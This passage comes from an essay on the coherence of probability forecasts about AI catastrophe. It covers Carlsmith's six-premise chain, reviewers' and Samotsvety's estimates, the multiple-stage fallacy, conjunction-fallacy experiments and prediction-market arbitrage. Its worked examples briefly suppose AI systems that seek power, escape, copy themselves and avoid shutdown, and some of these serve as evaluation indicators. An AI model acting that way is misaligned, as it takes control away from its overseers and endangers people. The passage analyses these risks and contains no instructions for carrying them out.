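| Product | 5.1% | 0.00002% | 30% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.00002% | 30% | 65% | 1% |

The reviewers' totals differ by a factor of millions, mostly because they disagree about the premises. Nearly every reviewer who gave a full set of numbers stated a total within a percentage point of the product of their own premise probabilities. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, since many of them probably got the total by multiplying. The table shows where they disagree. Thorstad doubts that safe systems will be much harder to build, and the superforecasters doubt that a disaster would grow into the loss of all human power. The superforecasters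 also gave only 40% to the last premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares used three broader steps and estimated more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that the gap between 5% and 77% is too large to come from method alone and must reflect different beliefs about AI.

Kokotajlo's numbers are the main exception. For both his 44% product and his 65% overall estimate to be right, he must give about a 38% chance of catastrophe in futures where at least one premise fails. He might well believe that, but he also worried that the staged format had lowered his product.

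The superforecasters' stated total is five times the product of their medians, but a mismatch between medians doesn't prove that any forecaster was incoherent. The group also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 but an 80% chance of APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ enough for both forecasts to be compatible, though perhaps not enough to justify such a large gap.

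Carlsmith never treated his 5% estimate as firm, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His central estimate had varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

He also checked his estimate against a three-premise version: 65% for APS systems, 35% for safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% for a catastrophe. Any future that meets all six premises also meets these three, so the shorter chain should have the higher probability, but it comes to 4.55%, against 5.14% for the longer one. The contradiction is tiny and easy to miss because both figures round to 5%. Raising the 20% to 23% would remove it.

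The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Eleven of its members then forecast AI risk, and the group combined their answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

| Question | Combined forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 3–91.5% |
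| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if developers build AGI by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |
| Developers build AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| Developers build AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |

Before they joined, five of the forecasters had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Their combined estimate of the probability of a takeover was 14%.

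The forecasts fit together reasonably well. The chance of AGI by 2070 must lie between 32% and 73%, so the chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to catastrophe lies between 12% and 28%. The 25% for a takeover by 2100 falls within that range. Even if it fell outside, a contradiction would be hard to prove, because the 38% for catastrophe includes catastrophes other than takeovers and has no deadline after AGI arrives. The 25% is five times Carlsmith's first total, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 25% covers 30 more years. Samotsvety reports that almost all its forecasters gave at least 5% for takeover by 2070, and many gave 10% or more.

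### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that dividing an event into many steps tends to make it look too unlikely, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his two examples is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail, though Trump went on to win it. The other is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, is to work. Kaufman describes the criticism and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

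Part of the criticism of these chains is that people forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. In the escape chain, the overall chance is 12% that a system escapes and spreads, and 6% that serious harm occurs. A forecaster who multiplied the 30% chance of escape by these two figures would get 0.2%, about a fourteenth of the correct 3%.

Even people who know the rule may not imagine the earlier steps vividly enough. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver judged the later stages, he was still picturing the Trump he expected to lose rather than one who had already won several states. In Carlsmith's chain, anyone judging the fifth premise has to imagine a world where power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, which may mean that people there are bad at responding to danger.

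But conditioning on one premise can also lower the probability of the next. Carlsmith expects serious failures to prompt product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, so the damage in the fourth premise might make the fifth less likely.

Conditioning also matters when forecasters update on news. If a reader becomes certain that developers will be able to build APS systems by 2070 and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. But keeping those numbers is doubtful, because if these systems arrive decades early, researchers will have had less time to make them safe. That is a reason to raise the probability of the third premise as well. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

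The second problem is that the chain omits other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges this and treats his product as a lower bound, since systems that don't meet his definition might also seek power, or someone might build APS systems out of curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. If each of six steps has a true chance of 95%, the whole chain has a 74% chance. Someone who is uneasy going above 80% and assigns that to each step gets 26%, and a sceptic can lower the product further by listing more steps.

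The same habit raises the total when a step is very unlikely. If Thorstad had been reluctant to go below 10% and had used that figure for the third and fifth premises, his total would have been 2,000 times higher. Reluctance to give extreme numbers therefore biases a chain downwards only when most of its steps are likely.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that splitting an event into alternative routes can inflate its estimated probability. Suppose a disaster can happen in 20 independent ways, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one happening is 18%. If a forecaster feels that 5% is the lowest reasonable estimate and assigns it to each route, the combined probability rises to 64%.

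Some of Carlsmith's reviewers, including Soares and Lifland, would rather list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival takes six successes and a forecaster gives each one 80%, the probability of survival is 26% and the probability of disaster is 74%. If the forecaster instead splits disaster into six steps and gives each one 80%, disaster gets 26% and survival gets 74%. A coherent forecaster would get the same answer from both lists, so trying both is a good check.

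Carlsmith defends chains by arguing that a direct forecast hides the steps without removing them. If an event requires six things to happen, a forecaster who gives a single number has still made assumptions about all six. Showing that one method is biased also doesn't show that another is better. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that his total of 5% means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. The two figures express the same forecast, so it is inconsistent to find 5% sensible but 95% rash.

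Kaufman says he did condition each step on the ones before, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He admits his first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He thinks chains generally work well, and says businesses that use them to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something get much better results than from a single guess. That is a fair point about the arithmetic, but a business can usually measure each step on thousands of customers, while nobody has a record of AI takeovers to measure. Kaufman also says it would take many more examples than Yudkowsky's two to find out whether chains usually help or hurt.

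### Why average steps give the wrong product

A chain of conditional forecasts can give a wrong final forecast even if the average probability at each step is sensible. Suppose an AI system has escaped, and defences are equally likely to be weak or strong.

| | Weak defences | Strong defences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System spreads | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Spread causes serious harm | 80% | 10% | 45% |
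| Both | 64% | 1% | 32.5% |

Multiplying the averages gives 45% × 45% = 20.25%, but the true chance of both spread and harm is 32.5%. If the system spreads, the chance that defences are weak rises from one half to eight ninths, which makes the chance of harm given spread about 72%. The product rule gives the correct 32.5% when the 45% chance of spread is multiplied by this figure instead of the average. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 12.25 percentage points.

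The error grows with the number of steps. With a third step at the same 80% and 10%, the averages multiply to 9%, but the true figure is 26%. If the scenario that makes one step more likely makes another less likely, the product of averages is too high instead. For example, an AI that spreads easily might also be easy to notice and stop, so that one scenario has an 80% chance of spread and a 10% chance of harm, and the other has the reverse. The chance of both spread and harm is then only 8%.

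Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises. Averaging their answers for each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the products gives 11.2%. The results differ because the reviewers who thought safe AI would be hard to build mostly also thought humans would lose control, and multiplying the averages ignores this correlation. The higher figure is the nine reviewers' average probability that all six premises are true, but it depends heavily on Kokotajlo and Lifland, so it isn't necessarily a better forecast.

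"Dissolving AI Risk", an analysis written for a prize contest, examined uncertainty about the steps by surveying people on Carlsmith's premises and combining their answers into many synthetic forecasts. The risk of catastrophe was below 1% in about a third of these forecasts and above 35% in 7.6% of them. The analysis summarised them with the geometric mean of odds, which was about 1.6%, whereas their ordinary mean was 9.65%.

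The main objection is that the geometric mean of odds isn't the probability of the event. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1% risk of catastrophe or one with a 49% risk. Out of 200 worlds, 100 of each kind, we should expect 1 + 49 = 50 catastrophes, so the probability is 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone who used it would refuse a bet that wins $80 if the catastrophe happens and loses $20 otherwise, although the bet gains $5 on average.

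The author replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining different people's forecasts, and that the shape of the distribution mattered more than any single summary. The geometric mean may be a good way to pool opinions, but if the synthetic forecasts represent worlds we might be living in, the total-probability rule requires the ordinary mean, so 9.65% is the right summary. Even that figure may be off if a synthetic forecast joins one person's answer on one premise to another person's answer on the next, because it then loses the same link between steps that halved the reviewers' total.

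The distribution is also partly a matter of choice. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. These distributions differ in a useful way only if some evidence could show which of the two probabilities applies.

### Forecasts before and after an indicator

Before new evidence arrives, a forecaster can check whether her planned reactions to it are coherent. By the total-probability rule, her forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts she would give after each possible result, weighted by the probability she assigns to that result.

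Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, and a 30% chance that by 2030 an evaluator will find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that finding would raise her catastrophe forecast to 20%, its absence must lower the forecast to about 5.7%, because 30% × 20% + 70% × 5.7% ≈ 10%. If she would instead stay at 10% without the finding, her forecasts contradict one another.

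Carlsmith applies this rule to himself in *Superforecasting the premises*. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their low numbers should make him less worried. How much less depends on what he expected. Suppose someone at 10% thought there was a 20% chance that the numbers would be high, and would have gone up to 20% if they were. Seeing low numbers should then bring that person down to 7.5%.

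The rule also limits how much change a forecaster can expect. Someone who gives 5% today can't coherently think they are more than 50% likely to give 10% or higher next year, because the average would then exceed 5% even if every other possible forecast were zero. Carlsmith's rise from 5% to more than 10% didn't break the rule, but he couldn't coherently have thought it probable in advance.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional forecasts to look for indicators that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named earlier events that would raise or lower that probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated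 how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction forecast if it did or did not happen.

The researchers scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer should remove. For the forecaster above, whose estimate of the risk would double from 10% to 20% after a yes, the answer should remove about 5% of her uncertainty, as measured by her expected Brier score.

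| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or free movement, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). The result is encouraging, but it is based on the forecasts of eight people, who spent a minute or less on each and had to estimate very small probabilities. The study also combined the experts' answers by multiplying their average extinction forecast, 17%, by the average factor by which they expected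 each event to change it. Like other averages of conditional forecasts, these combined forecasts can be incoherent.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

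| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, so they disagreed about the later steps, as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. It also isn't clear that the debate caused the smaller fall in the concerned group's median, since many participants gave other reasons for changing their forecasts.

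The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

The gap can close because the two sides disagree about how likely a yes is, even though neither can expect its own forecast to move on average. Suppose the concerned side gives a yes a 40% chance, and would move its forecast from 20% to 26% after a yes and to 16% after a no. The sceptics give a yes a 20% chance and would barely move their forecast either way. If the real chance is 30%, the concerned side's forecast will average 19% afterwards, so the gap closes by about a point on average. If both sides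 had given a yes the same probability and that probability was right, the average gap would not have changed.

Other questions would also resolve by 2030, but their effects can't simply be added up. An AI that evaluators catch seeking power can probably also write and deploy software by itself, so a yes on one question makes a yes on another less surprising. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't measure these correlations, so we don't know whether five such questions would close a quarter of the gap or hardly more than one question would.

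## Experiments on human probability judgement

The contradictions in AI surveys are mostly between groups or between averages, so it is hard to tell how any one person reasoned. Psychologists have studied the same kind of error since the 1970s, using questions about politics, medicine and the weather. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes the experiment that comes closest to real forecasting. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year.

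The forecasters' geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension of relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The nesting rule requires the opposite order, since relations could also be suspended without an invasion. The forecasters made a similar error about oil, giving 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices.

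Raising the probability of a break in relations from 0.14% to 0.47%, the figure given for a break together with an invasion of Poland, would remove the contradiction, but the estimate would probably still be too low. If half of all breaks would come with an invasion, the probability of a break should be 0.94%, nearly seven times the stated figure. Contradictions about rare disasters can be large as ratios and still pass a consistency check that uses betting measures. Here the arbitrage profit is under 0.002, and the logarithmic measure is about 0.001, a tenth of the threshold for failing.

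### Why a story can seem likelier

A sudden break in relations is hard to picture without a cause, and the invasion supplies one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance and thinks a break in relations would follow 40% of the time. The probability of both is 0.4%, but the 40% comes to mind first, and a forecaster who adjusts downwards from there may not adjust far enough.

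A plausible motive has the same effect. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked four possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that finding also said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive makes the finding less probable, because he might have killed for revenge or in self-defence.

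In both experiments each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have reminded one group of Istanbul forecasters of a danger the other had overlooked. If so, the other group had reason to raise its forecast, but the two published numbers still can't both be right.

### When one person sees both statements

A person commits what Tversky and Kahneman call the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination more probable than one of its parts. In the best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank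 teller.

The students seem to have judged probability by resemblance, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman call representativeness. When other students ranked a list of such statements by how well Linda fitted each, their average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the average ranking by probability. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Expertise in the subject didn't help. The researchers asked 103 hospital doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. One patient was a woman with blood clots in her lungs, a condition in which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. Her list included partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis with shortness of breath. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

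The error rate depends heavily on the wording and the format:

| Problem | People | Share committing the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Linda: choose which statement to bet $10 on | 60 | 56% |
| Heart attacks: what percentage of men have had one, and what percentage have had one and are over 55 | 147 | 65% |
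| The same, asked as a number out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| The same, after also estimating how many are over 55 | 360 | 11% |

### Did participants misread the questions?

Many critics think the participants answered a different question. Next to "feminist bank teller", the words "bank teller" may suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case the popular answer isn't a mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman tested this with the doctors, 60 of the 62 they asked said they had read a symptom as one of possibly several. *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* cites an experiment by Moro in which violations stayed common even though the list included "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate statement.

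In one betting game, students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was RGRRR and another was GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does too, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one. People may take "probable" to mean plausible, or read "and" loosely, but the game avoids both words.

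Gigerenzer (1991) objects more broadly that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory. He has argued elsewhere that its rules apply to repeatable events, not to single ones such as Linda's career. But people also commit the conjunction fallacy when judging ordinary weather, which repeats. The conjunction rule also doesn't depend on his view of probability, because several rival theories of belief contain it too, as Tversky and Kahneman point out.

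The objection about frequencies is stronger. Asking for a number out of 100 men cut the error rate in the heart-attack problem from 65% to 25%, presumably because people could picture one group inside the other. Costello and Watts (2012) report in *Surprisingly Rational* that such formats typically reduce the error rate in problems like Linda's from above 80% to between 20% and 40%, but the format made little difference in their own weather experiment. Forecasters could still try the method by asking in how many of 100 imagined futures an AI escapes, and in how many of those it also does serious harm.

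### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) starts from the idea that people assign probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. In the theory, each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative K is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(K)).

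An event has at least as much support when its description lists its parts as when it doesn't. When people judge each part separately, the parts' combined support is at least as high as when they are listed together. Listing the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, therefore tends to raise the judged probability of the event, while unpacking the alternative lowers it.

Suppose three candidates are standing for an office, and each has a support of 2 when named. Someone judging the first candidate lumps the others together as "somebody else", with a support of 3 instead of 4. The first candidate's probability is then 2/(2 + 3) = 40%. Judging the other two the same way brings the total to 120%. With only two candidates, there are no others to lump together, and the probabilities add up to 100%. *Support Theory* reports that in experiments, totals are about right for two complementary events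 and too high for more. Brenner and Koehler, in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, attribute the excess to the lumping, which makes the alternatives seem weaker and so inflates the probability of the candidate being judged.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people estimate a probability by calling examples to mind, and that a description naming unusual examples can lower the estimate by leading them to search for cases that are hard to find. This might have happened in the AI researcher survey, where people first had to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over and then judged all occupations.

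### Dependence on the categories offered

If people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, their judgements should also depend on how a questionnaire divides up the possibilities. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a test with three medical cases. Some participants saw a short list with two named diagnoses and an "other" option, while others saw a long list that broke "other" into specific diagnoses. The probabilities in each list should have added up to 100%, and each of the two diagnoses named in both lists should have received the same probability in the short list as in the long one.

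The totals exceeded 100% whether people answered in numbers, in words or on a scale with both. The excess was significantly larger with the long list. Many surveys prevent such totals by making respondents divide exactly 100%, but this may only hide the problem. If splitting "other" into five options raises its combined probability, the probability of the options already named must fall. A survey that offers one bad outcome and four good or neutral ones could then get a lower probability of disaster than a survey with the proportions reversed, even from the same people.

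### The length of the forecast period

People may also pay too little attention to how long an event has to happen. A forecaster shows time-scope insensitivity if she gives an event nearly the same probability of happening within one year as within three. Probabilities of 20% within one year and 21% within three satisfy the deadline rule, but they imply that almost all the risk falls in the first year. If the annual risk were constant, a 20% chance within one year would imply a 49% chance within three.

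Insensitivity makes accidental contradictions much more likely. Suppose the forecaster answers the two questions on different days, and each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If her underlying views are 20% for the shorter period and 21% for the longer one, she will give the shorter period the higher probability about 44% of the time. If they are 20% and 49%, she will almost never do so.

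Reversals should also be rarer when the questions are next to each other. Tversky and Kahneman had 96 students rank possible results for a runner named Peter by likelihood. None ranked a mile in under 4 minutes above a mile in under 4 minutes 6 seconds. Yet 76% ranked the combination of a fast second half and a mile in under 4 minutes above at least one of its two parts. Deadlines, like finishing times, are points on a single scale, and most people notice that such events are nested when they see them together.

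### Sound reasoning with random error

Costello and Watts argue that people do follow probability theory, but with random errors. In their model, someone who estimates the chance of rain recalls many past days and counts the rainy ones, with a small probability d of misreading each day. If the correct proportion is P, the average estimate is

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d at 10%, a true probability of 2% produces an average estimate of 11.6%, and a true probability of 98% produces one of 88.4%. The misreadings are random, but when rain is rare there are far more dry days to misread as wet than wet days to misread as dry, so the average estimate moves towards 50%.

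The model yields the same totals as support theory. Estimates for an event and its complement add up to 100% on average (11.6% + 88.4%), while the estimates for n separate parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d, or 40 points for five parts. Inflated totals therefore can't be used to tell which theory is right. The conjunction fallacy arises because estimates vary randomly around their averages. If nearly every cold day is also cloudy, "cold" and "cold and cloudy" have almost the same true probability, and this variation will put their estimates in the wrong order up to half the time.

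To test the model, Costello and Watts looked for combinations of judgements in which the errors should cancel. One is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

which is zero under probability theory. They asked 83 people about 12 pairs of weather conditions in Ireland. The participants committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, but the combination averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. It is hard to see why a set of unrelated shortcuts would balance so well.

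Their second experiment, with 66 people, supports the model less clearly. The same combination averaged −3.90 points and a similar one averaged 3.82. These errors happen to have opposite signs, which is why the two together average the −0.01 that Costello and Watts stress. They also found that people with noisier judgements committed the fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of that correlation comes from their measure of noise, which rises whenever someone gives high probabilities to combinations, whatever the reason.

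### Which account fits better

In the basic model, random error can't produce a fallacy rate above 50% or reverse the order of the average estimates for two nested events. The 85% rate for Linda exceeds that limit, but Costello and Watts reply that Linda is an unusually misleading problem, and that experiments which rule out misreadings find rates between 10% and 50%. The Istanbul averages are harder to reconcile with the basic model. Zhu and colleagues describe a later version in which people misread combinations more often than single events. The added noise pulls estimates for combinations further towards 50%, which can put even the averages in the wrong order.

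Some results that seem to favour the story explanation also fit the noise explanation. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% chose the combination. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, only 29% did. They attribute the drop to the missing causal link. But most men who have had heart attacks are over 55, so the two true probabilities in the original problem are close together, and noise in people's estimates could easily reverse their order. With an unrelated man, the probabilities are much further apart, so noise is less likely to reverse them.

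*Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) argues that recent experiments contradict the noise explanation of the conjunction fallacy, and that this explanation wouldn't show people to be rational anyway, because judgements distorted by noise would still be systematically biased. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* gives two other mechanisms. People may average the probabilities of the parts, which puts the combination above the less likely part. Or they may respond to how strongly the evidence supports a statement. For example, Linda's description might lower the chance that she is a bank teller from 2% to 1% and raise the chance that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.2% to 0.8%. The description then supports "feminist bank teller" even though "bank teller" is still more probable.

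Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the average of two probabilities lies between them. In the running problem, 48% of the students ranked the combination above both of its parts.

Zhu and colleagues offer a different reason for estimates that lean towards 50%. In their model, called the Bayesian sampler, a person remembers or imagines N cases, finds S in which the event happens, and reports

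(S + β) / (N + 2β),

where β reflects a prior belief about which probabilities are common. The correction is sensible for small samples. A forecaster who imagines ten futures without a disaster shouldn't conclude that disaster is impossible, and with β = 1 she reports 1/12, or about 8%. But if she does this for five separate kinds of disaster, her answers add up to 42%, while the same method gives 8% for "any of the five".

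The forecaster has given up coherence across the questions for accuracy on each one. This is consistent with the theorem that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better, because she would have to consider all the questions together to find that coherent set.

The two models make the same average predictions for single events and combinations of events when d equals β/(N + 2β), but they differ on conditional probabilities. Zhu and colleagues had 59 people judge probabilities involving two pairs of closely related conditions, "icy" and "frosty" weather and "normal" and "typical" weather. For each pair, they calculated four combinations of the judgements that should average zero if Costello and Watts's noise model is right. Seven of the eight differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 people, and the noise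 model best fitted those of 18. In a further experiment with 84 people and less closely related conditions, these combinations were close to zero. The noise model also fitted the spread of individual answers at least as well as the sampler, if people draw large mental samples. I think the evidence slightly favours the sampler for conditional forecasts.

### Training and forecasting skill

Statistical training helps people avoid the conjunction fallacy only when they can see that one event contains the other. When Tversky and Kahneman placed the two Linda statements in a list of eight, 89% of students without statistical training committed the fallacy, as did 85% of doctoral students in decision science. When they simplified the problem and had people rate each statement, the share fell to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, compared with 82% among untrained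 students. Training seems not to have changed the students' impression of Linda, but to have helped them notice that a rule of probability took precedence over it. Forecasters who answer linked questions weeks apart don't see the questions together, so they aren't reminded of the rule.

A separate problem is that people often confuse the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. An AI that is going to escape might have a 90% chance of failing a safety test, but that doesn't mean an AI that fails the test has a 90% chance of escaping. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports that teaching analysts to organise the information improved their estimates of conditional probabilities. It also calculates that in an earlier experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel, people's probabilities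 for two complementary hypotheses added up to only 91.6% on average. Neither support theory nor simple noise explains such a shortfall.

More careful thinkers may make fewer random errors but still make systematic ones. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking gave slightly too little weight to how common something was to begin with. Less reflective people made larger errors, but these cancelled out more when averaged. Pooling many skilled forecasts might therefore leave a shared bias in place.

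The superforecasters' orderly medians in the 2022 tournament on existential risk are only weak evidence that forecasting skill makes forecasts coherent, because the nesting in those questions was easy to see. Trained students also did better on such questions. The professional forecasters in Istanbul, by contrast, saw only one version of each question.

### What could carry over to AI forecasts

None of these experiments asked about AI, so any link to AI forecasts is an inference. In the AI researcher survey, the average probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction through AI in general. This looks more like the Istanbul result than like noise, because equal amounts of noise on both questions wouldn't have reversed the averages.

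Unpacking and the pull towards 50% are more likely to affect estimates for lists of separate AI risks. Both could have inflated the estimates in the MIT and Queensland study, though the experts might also be right about many of the risks.

The size of the effects is harder to carry over to AI forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and warn that the results don't show how common such errors are. People can also judge the weather from thousands of remembered days, whereas they have to imagine cases to forecast an AI takeover. That could make a vivid scenario more influential or the answers noisier. Researchers could distinguish these effects by asking the same forecasters the same linked AI questions several times, months apart. Errors that kept the same direction each time would suggest the influence of a persuasive story rather than noise. Researchers have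 begun to compare people with language models in this area, as in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*.

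## Prediction markets

In theory, contradictory prices shouldn't last in a market where people bet real money, because anyone who spots a contradiction can profit by trading on it, and the trade pushes the prices back into line. This works well for basketball games that finish the same evening, but much less well for contracts that take years to settle, as many contracts about AI do.

### The trades

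On Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, a YES contract pays $1 if an event happens and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose a question has three possible answers, exactly one of which must be right, and the YES contracts cost 45, 35 and 28 cents. These prices add up to 108 cents, so a trader can buy NO on all three answers for 55 + 65 + 72 = 192 cents. Two of the answers must be wrong, so she collects $2 and keeps 8 cents. If the YES prices added up to 92 cents, she could buy all three YES contracts and collect $1.

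When a contract on a narrower event costs more than one on a wider event that includes it, a trader can make the Dutch book described earlier by buying YES on the wider event and NO on the narrower one. If the narrower contract costs 82 cents and the wider one 70, she pays 70 + 18 = 88 cents and gets back at least $1, or $2 if only the wider event happens. Her purchases raise the price of the wider contract and lower that of the narrower one, so the gap shrinks until it no longer covers the cost of trading.

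Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for such gaps in 173 basketball games. A team that wins by a large margin has also won, so a contract on the large win should never cost more than one on a win by any margin. Traders could have profited from violations of this rule 290 times, mostly near the end of a game, and the gaps lasted a median of 16 seconds. In about three quarters of the cases, there weren't enough contracts on offer to spend $100. Someone who put up to $100 into every gap would have made about $560 in total, and the $2 payout never occurred.

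These were nearly ideal conditions, with no trading fees, clear rules and settlement within hours.

### How much traders have made

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues (2025) studied Polymarket questions that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. There were more than 10,000 markets, so they looked for links only between those with the same topic and end date. They reduced each large market to its four most traded answers plus "anything else", then asked a language model to list every combination of answers that could come true together. These combinations are atoms, and linked markets have fewer of them than unrelated ones.

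Among political markets ending on the day of the 2024 US election, the model flagged 1,576 of 46,360 pairs as linked. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them. Many of the rejected pairs were only loosely related, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency. In others, the model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college.

| Location of the gap | Estimated profit |
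|---|---|
| Between YES and NO on one contract | $10.6 million |
| Between the answers in one market | $29.0 million |
| Between separate markets | $0.1 million |

Gaps between separate markets produced only about 0.2% of the profit. But the method would have missed many of the links that matter for AI forecasts. Markets on the same event "before 2028" and "before 2030" have different end dates, so Saguillo and colleagues would not have compared them. They also required a group of answers in one market to be equivalent to a group in the other. This excludes one-way links, such as a team that wins the final having to win its semifinal first, which they left for future work.

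The $29.0 million may also be far too high. The study treated one account's trades within about an hour as a single strategy, so someone who bought one answer and then changed their mind could be counted as an arbitrageur. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) counted only complete sets of contracts bought within ten minutes, or contracts that a trader exchanged through Polymarket's conversion system within about ten seconds of acquiring them. It found $291,424 in profit for the same year, about 1% of the earlier figure. These rules would miss slower traders, so the true amount could be higher.

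They left out gaps between the YES and NO prices of a single contract because both prices come from the same list of orders. In a week of data with more than 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between these prices and attributed all of them to the data feed.

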